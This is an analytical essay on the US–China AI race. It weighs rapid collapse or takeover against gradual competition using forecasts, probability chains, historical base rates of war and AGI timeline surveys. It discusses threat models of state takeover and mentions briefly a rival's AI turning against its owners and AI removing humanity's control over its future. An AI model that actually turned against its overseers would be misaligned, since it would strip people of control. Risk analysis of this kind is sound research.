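Several states could do well in a competition over adoption. In *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion*, Culbreth (2026) quotes the China specialist Kyle Chan as saying that Beijing is running "a different kind of race", centred on adoption. Kapoor and Narayanan thought in 2025 that China was well behind the United States in cloud computing, digitisation and workforce training, although it has many more industrial robots. Segal says superintelligence is "not a given", because it may need new kinds of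 models and further breakthroughs. He advises the United States to prepare for an uncertain distribution of AI power, with some of it held by companies.

Gradual competition could still be dangerous. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon expects nuclear deterrence to survive AGI but worries that AGI could put weapons of mass destruction within reach of many more people and weaken social cohesion. In *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, Singer thinks China's push to put AI everywhere could bring both rapid growth and unrest. A government facing unrest at home might become more cautious abroad or look for a foreign enemy.

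### What the evidence from 2026 adds

In May 2026 the American economy looked much as Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted. They cite the journalist Derek Thompson, who noted that growth was average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and jobs and wages were rising even in occupations that had seemed easy to automate. China's models remained only months behind American ones, and no government had seized an AI laboratory.

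The state of the economy is weak evidence about whether rapid collapse or gradual competition is more likely, because people who predict explosive growth don't expect it until AI can do nearly all work.

Software developers have adopted AI in months. By early February 2026, nine months after its release, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code was earning more than $2.5 billion a year, according to the AI Futures Project. Hospitals and armies will probably be slower, because programmers can install a new tool in minutes and test its work easily. But programming is the skill that matters most for automating AI research, so AI progress could accelerate sharply while the rest of the economy is still adopting older models.

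Kapoor and Narayanan accept that attackers don't have to wait for wide adoption. A hospital needs years to reorganise around AI, but a small team can use a new model to attack the hospital's computers on the day the model is released. They respond that governments should invest in resilience. Conquering a country would take much more than a cyberattack, so their argument about slow adoption still works fairly well against takeover, though less well against a crisis that begins with a cyberattack.

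They also concede they could be wrong about self-improvement and want early-warning systems for it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI's slow effects so far don't show that it resembles earlier technologies. No earlier technology could help design its successor, so the history of electricity may be a poor guide once AI can do most research.

The American government also became more willing to intervene during the year. On 12 June it used an export-control directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The government thereby treated a commercial product as a strategic asset within weeks of an alarm about its abilities, though restricting customers is far less drastic than sabotage or a threat of war.

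On balance, the evidence from 2026 is stronger for slow economic change than for slow progress in AI itself. Kapoor and Narayanan's case is strongest for the next few years and for most of the economy, and weakest for any period after AI can do AI research without much human help.

### One estimate of how the race ends

One forecaster who expects superintelligence soon has published probabilities for three final outcomes. In the unipolar outcome, one nation gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it to control the future. In the multipolar outcome, no nation keeps such an advantage before the end of the century. In an existential catastrophe, AI or war destroys humanity, or AI takes away humanity's power to decide its future.

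The forecaster gives a two-thirds chance that the leading project attempts the unipolar outcome and a one-quarter chance that such an attempt avoids catastrophe, so the chance of a successful unipolar outcome is 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6, or about 17 percent. Otherwise, the project attempts the multipolar outcome, which has a three-quarters chance of avoiding catastrophe, so the chance of a successful multipolar outcome is 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, or 25 percent. The remaining 7/12, or about 58 percent, is the chance of catastrophe.

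The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends entirely on three personal judgements, and modest changes to them would alter it substantially. If half of the unipolar attempts avoided catastrophe, the unipolar outcome would be the forecaster's second most likely at 33 percent, and catastrophe would fall to 42 percent. The 17 percent estimate also looks high given the forecaster's own comments. In reply to a reader, they said that a decisive strategic advantage was achievable with a large secret lead and solved alignment, but that this combination was unlikely.

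The estimate also excludes attempts at domination that fail without causing a catastrophe. Rivals might catch up, or their nuclear weapons might still protect them. If 40 percent of unipolar attempts ended that way, and the rest succeeded or ended in catastrophe in the original proportions, the multipolar outcome would rise to about 52 percent, while the unipolar outcome would fall to 10 percent and catastrophe to 38 percent.

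The most important omission is a long rivalry without superintelligence. The forecaster thinks someone will very likely build superintelligence eventually, and puts the chance of this happening by the end of 2031 at about 50 percent. But governments plan for particular decades, and superintelligence may not exist in the decade they are planning for. The table keeps the original estimates for what happens after superintelligence arrives and changes only the chance that it has arrived by a given date.

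| Chance that superintelligence has arrived | Unipolar | Multipolar | Catastrophe | Rivalry without superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 17% | 25% | 58% | 0% |
| 50% | 8% | 13% | 29% | 50% |
| 20% | 3% | 5% | 12% | 80% |

Even on the forecaster's dates, continued rivalry is the most likely situation at the end of 2031. Someone who accepted all the forecaster's other estimates but expected slower progress would spend most of their effort preparing for gradual competition.

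### The six premises as a chain

The takeover argument depends on six premises, from a trigger event to a winner that chooses to rule. If each has a 50 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones do, the chance of all six is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6 percent. At 80 percent each, it is about 26 percent. For the argument to be more likely right than wrong, the premises would have to average about 89 percent.

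The trigger event looks like the most plausible premise. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median 62 percent chance that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. They also gave an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Gaining power over nuclear-armed states is much less plausible.

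A reader who agreed might put 80 percent on the trigger, 20 percent on overcoming nuclear deterrence and 50 percent on each of the other premises, which multiply to 1 percent. A reader who thought superintelligence would probably defeat deterrence might raise that premise to 80 percent and get 4 percent.

A collapse that leaves no ruler takes fewer steps than a takeover. It takes a trigger, an aggressive response and a rival that fights back hard enough to break the existing order. If each step has a 50 percent chance, the chance of all three is 12.5 percent. Someone who thinks takeover is improbable can therefore still take the danger of collapse seriously.

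People tend to overestimate the probability of chains of events like these when they hear them as a story. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in the next year. The average estimate was 0.14 percent. Another group considered a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension, and gave it 0.47 percent. The second estimate should not have been higher, because a suspension after an invasion is only one of the ways a suspension could happen. The invasion gave forecasters a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine. Details such as a stolen model or a frightened president can make an AI scenario seem more likely in the same way.

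Multiplying the probabilities of successive stages can also give an answer that is much too low. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50 percent chance at each, for a total of about 2 percent, and Trump won. One unlikely win doesn't prove the estimate was wrong, but it was probably too low, because a candidate who survives the first few stages has shown a strength that also helps in the later ones.

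The takeover premises are connected in the same way, mainly through the speed of AI progress. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that progress is fast, in which case each of the six premises has an 85 percent chance of holding, and a 70 percent chance that it is slow, in which case each has a 35 percent chance. Someone who didn't know whether progress would be fast or slow would give each premise 50 percent, multiply, and get 1.6 percent. The correct probability that all six hold is 0.3 × 0.85⁶ + 0.7 × 0.35⁶, or about 11 percent. Estimating each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones hold avoids this error in principle, but few people raise their estimates enough as they go down the list.

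A chain also covers only one route. A state might gain control through a secret project that never caused alarm, through decades of faster growth, or because its rival's AI turned against its owners. If five independent routes each had a 2 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be almost 10 percent.

Some of these corrections raise the estimate and others lower it, and nobody knows exactly by how much. A 1 to 10 percent chance of takeover by the emergency route this century seems defensible. A more precise figure would rest mostly on a guess about speed.

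### What history suggests about power transitions and war

Forecasters often begin with a base rate, which is how often something happened in similar cases. The political scientist Graham Allison examined sixteen cases over five centuries in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and found that twelve ended in war. He called this pattern the Thucydides Trap, after the historian who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on Sparta's fear of Athens' growing power.

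Critics object that Allison had to decide what counted as a case. Japan attacked the United States in 1941, but its economy was far smaller and it was not about to overtake any rival. Peaceful transitions are also easy to miss, because historians write less about them. If Allison had overlooked ten peaceful cases, the proportion ending in war would drop from 75 to 46 percent.

Whether a case came before or after nuclear weapons may matter more. Twelve of the fourteen earlier cases on Allison's list ended in war. Both later cases, the Cold War and the rise of reunified Germany, ended without one. Two cases are too few to prove that nuclear weapons keep the peace. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for small samples estimates the chance of war by adding one to the number of wars and two to the number of cases, then dividing. For a transition in the nuclear age, this gives (0 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 25 percent.

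The AI race also fits Allison's pattern poorly. In his cases, the ruling power usually fears that a rising one will overtake it, but in AI the ruling power is ahead and the rising power has more reason to fear the future. Even if the 75 percent figure is right, it covers transitions that mostly lasted decades. Spread evenly over forty years, a 75 percent chance of war is about 3.4 percent a year, which is of little use for estimating the risk of war in a crisis lasting a few months.

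Great powers have not fought each other since 1945, unless China counted as one in 1950, when its troops fought Americans in Korea. If it didn't, 81 years have passed without such a war, and Laplace's rule gives about a 1.2 percent chance of one each year, or 11 percent over a decade. If it did, the chances double to about 2.4 percent and 22 percent.

The long peace may also be partly luck. In 2018 the computer scientist Aaron Clauset compared it with earlier variation in the frequency and size of wars, and found that it would have to last roughly another century before statistics alone could distinguish it from a chance quiet spell. Deterrence may still have helped, but the long peace is weaker evidence for that than its eighty years might suggest.

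Neither Allison's twelve wars nor any others have produced a ruler of the whole world, which is a good reason to start with a low estimate for takeover. People who expect rapid collapse reply that no earlier contestant had superintelligence. This is a fair objection, because a base rate is less reliable the less the past cases resemble the new one. But if they set aside the record of failed bids for domination for this reason, they can't then use the record of power transitions to show that war is likely.

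A collapse can also happen during a long rivalry. If the chance of collapse were only 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one collapse over thirty years would be 26 percent. Gradual competition is therefore safer than a sprint only if the competitors keep the yearly risk low for decades.

### How accurate long-range forecasts have been

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting predictions from 284 political experts. He reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that the experts did little better than someone assigning equal odds to every outcome, and worse than simple statistical rules. He later found that some people, now called superforecasters, were reliably accurate, but mostly on questions that resolved within about a year.

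Forecasts of the AI race extend much further ahead. In a 2023 study, Tetlock and colleagues tested long-range predictions that experts had made in 1988 and 1997, some for 25 years ahead. To give the experts a fair chance, they chose two things that change slowly, national borders and the number of countries with nuclear weapons. Specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists did, but they had no advantage on borders, where accuracy also declined faster with time.

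That offers modest support for listening to specialists, but only on some questions. How many countries will have advanced chip factories in 2040 resembles the questions that Tetlock's specialists answered well. Whether a president will bomb a data centre is a different kind of question, because the answer could depend on one meeting. Experts also have no past intelligence explosions to learn from.

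In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6 percent. Two companies' systems achieved this in July 2025. Forecasters had raised their expectations by the start of that year, perhaps too far. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that they overestimated that year's progress, but not by enough to justify a large change of view.

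People who agree about AI test scores can still disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and the company Mechanize, which expects human-level AI much later. They disagree less about how fast scores will rise than about whether high scores mean human-level AI is close, so more accurate predictions of scores won't settle their disagreement.

### Current forecasts of AGI and great-power war

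Forecasters on Metaculus gave AGI a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50 percent chance by 2033, as of February 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Their median estimate had once been fifty years away. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) reviewed surveys, models and possible bottlenecks, and concluded that AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier.

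A panel of AI experts expected AGI later, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The panel's median member gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happened, the median date was 2050, which implies about a 40 percent chance by 2050 (half of 80 percent).

| Forecasters | Event | When asked | Forecast |
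|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | AGI | February 2026 | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
| Expert panel | AGI | April–May 2026 | 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 80% by 2100 |
| Superforecasters | AGI | April–May 2026 | 40% by 2047, 80% by 2100 |
| Kokotajlo | AI automates programming | April 2026 | 50% by mid-2028 |
| Lifland | AI automates programming | April 2026 | 50% by mid-2030 |

The forecasts differ partly because they use different definitions. The panel's AGI must outperform a professional in the top tenth of every occupation that isn't mainly physical, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Kokotajlo and Lifland use a much narrower milestone, which a company reaches when it would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. They also assume that only technical limits slow AI down, so their forecasts leave out the government intervention that the takeover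 argument is about.

The panel's forecast may be too slow. It predicted that by the end of 2026, the best AI would complete programming tasks that take a skilled person about 3.4 hours, succeeding four times out of five. Before the survey closed in May, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. But forecasts of fast progress aren't very stable, since Kokotajlo's date had moved forward by more than a year in three months.

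A simple model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* shows why. It assumes that the gain from AI, meaning programmers' speed-up minus one, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo thinks that AI now makes programmers twice as fast, that the gain doubles every five months, and that AI will automate programming when the speed-up reaches twentyfold. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. If the gain doubled every ten months, it would take 42 months. If AI now made programmers only 1.04 times as fast, the lowest figure Kokotajlo considers plausible, it would take about 44 months even if the gain doubled every five months. Estimates of today's speed-up range from 1.04 times to the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic employees reported in April.

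*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the survey asked experts what share of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 to describe AI progress. *Introducing LEAP*, which presented the panel's first results in November 2025, reported the answers as probabilities, with the average expert seeing a 23 percent chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28 percent chance of slow progress. Rapid progress meant, for example, that AI outcompeted every human software engineer and compressed years of research into weeks. An expert who was sure that 23 percent of the panel would choose "rapid" could answer "23" while thinking that rapid progress had almost no chance.

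Surveys about war can be misread in the same way. In an Atlantic Council survey of strategists published in February 2025, about 40 percent expected another world war within ten years. That is the share who answered yes, and the average probability they would give could be well below or above 40 percent. Forecasts of nuclear catastrophe are much lower. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), experts gave a median chance of about 5 percent that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people in a short period by 2045, and superforecasters gave about 1 percent. A great-power war could happen without nuclear weapons killing that many people, so these forecasts don't contradict the strategists.

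Few forecasts connect war with AI directly. The professional Metaculus forecasters in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2022) considered AI in nuclear command, tensions between the United States and China, and nuclear use, but in separate categories and before the release of ChatGPT. A more useful forecast would compare the chance of war after a year of very fast AI progress with the chance after a year of slow progress.

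### Why speed decides so much

The Forecasting Research Institute made that kind of comparison for catastrophe. Its median expert put the chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period by 2100 at 2 percent if progress is slow until 2030 and 10 percent if it is rapid. Both are far below the single forecaster's 58 percent, which also counts outcomes where people survive but lose control. The wider definition explains some of the gap, but probably not most.

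Speed has a similar effect in the example of the fast and slow worlds. Raising the chance of the fast world from 10 to 60 percent raises the chance that all six premises hold from about 4 to about 23 percent. Two people could agree about how governments behave, what nuclear weapons can survive and how well AI obeys its owners, and still give chances of takeover that differ almost sixfold.

Arguments about AI and war often go nowhere partly because analysts assume different timescales. Those who say rivals will adapt usually picture years of warning, while those who say they can't usually picture weeks. Georgetown Law's *Diffuse and Democratize* warns that a government that commits too heavily to either timescale could waste scarce resources. Expecting a fast race can also help cause one. Arbel and Tokson argue that each country's investment looks aggressive to the other, so a government that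 prepares for a fast race gives its rival a reason to speed up.

### Signs that should shift the odds

Some events would be more likely on one path than on the other.

| What to watch | Points towards rapid collapse | Points towards gradual competition |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of AI research | Each doubling takes less time than the last | The pace levels off although AI writes most of the code |
| Gap between American and Chinese models | It grows beyond a year and keeps growing | It stays at some months or closes |
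| Physical production | Robots build factories and other robots, and output doubles within a year | Building a factory or power station still takes years |
| Access to the best models | Companies keep them secret for many months, and governments control who may use them | Companies sell them widely soon after training |
| Control of laboratories | A government merges them or takes over their computing power | Several companies keep competing |
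| Nuclear forces | China mounts many more warheads, or states shorten the time for a launch decision | Forces become harder to find without going on higher alert |
| Diplomacy | Alert channels fall silent during an incident | Inspectors gain access to data centres |

How much a sign should change the estimated chance of rapid collapse depends on how much more likely the sign is under rapid collapse than under gradual competition. Suppose someone gives rapid collapse a 10 percent chance, then sees a sign that is four times as likely if a collapse is coming. The odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, so the estimate becomes about 31 percent. A sign that is equally likely on both paths shouldn't change the estimate, however alarming it looks. More spending on data centres is almost equally likely on both, because a country needs them for wide adoption as well as for a sprint.

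The pace of research and the speed of construction would probably be the most informative signs. Reliable published measurements of how much AI speeds up a laboratory's work would help settle whether progress compounds, and satellite images can show how quickly factories are built. Secrecy and nuclear alerts are more ambiguous because a government might adopt either out of mistaken fear. They would raise the danger of war even if they revealed nothing about the technology.

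Reassuring signs need to be interpreted as carefully as alarming ones. A quiet year before AI automates research doesn't favor either view, because people on both sides expect it, and a treaty could break down as soon as one government thought AGI was close. Several years in which AI did nearly all AI research and progress still failed to accelerate would be much stronger evidence of gradual competition.

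The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) advises officials to ask whether the evidence that would change their minds is likely to arrive in time. In an intelligence explosion, it might not arrive in time. In the earlier example, doublings of research ability take twelve months, then six, then three and so on, so the series would fit inside two years. Officials would need to see at least two doublings to tell that the pace was increasing, and by then eighteen of the twenty-four months would have passed.
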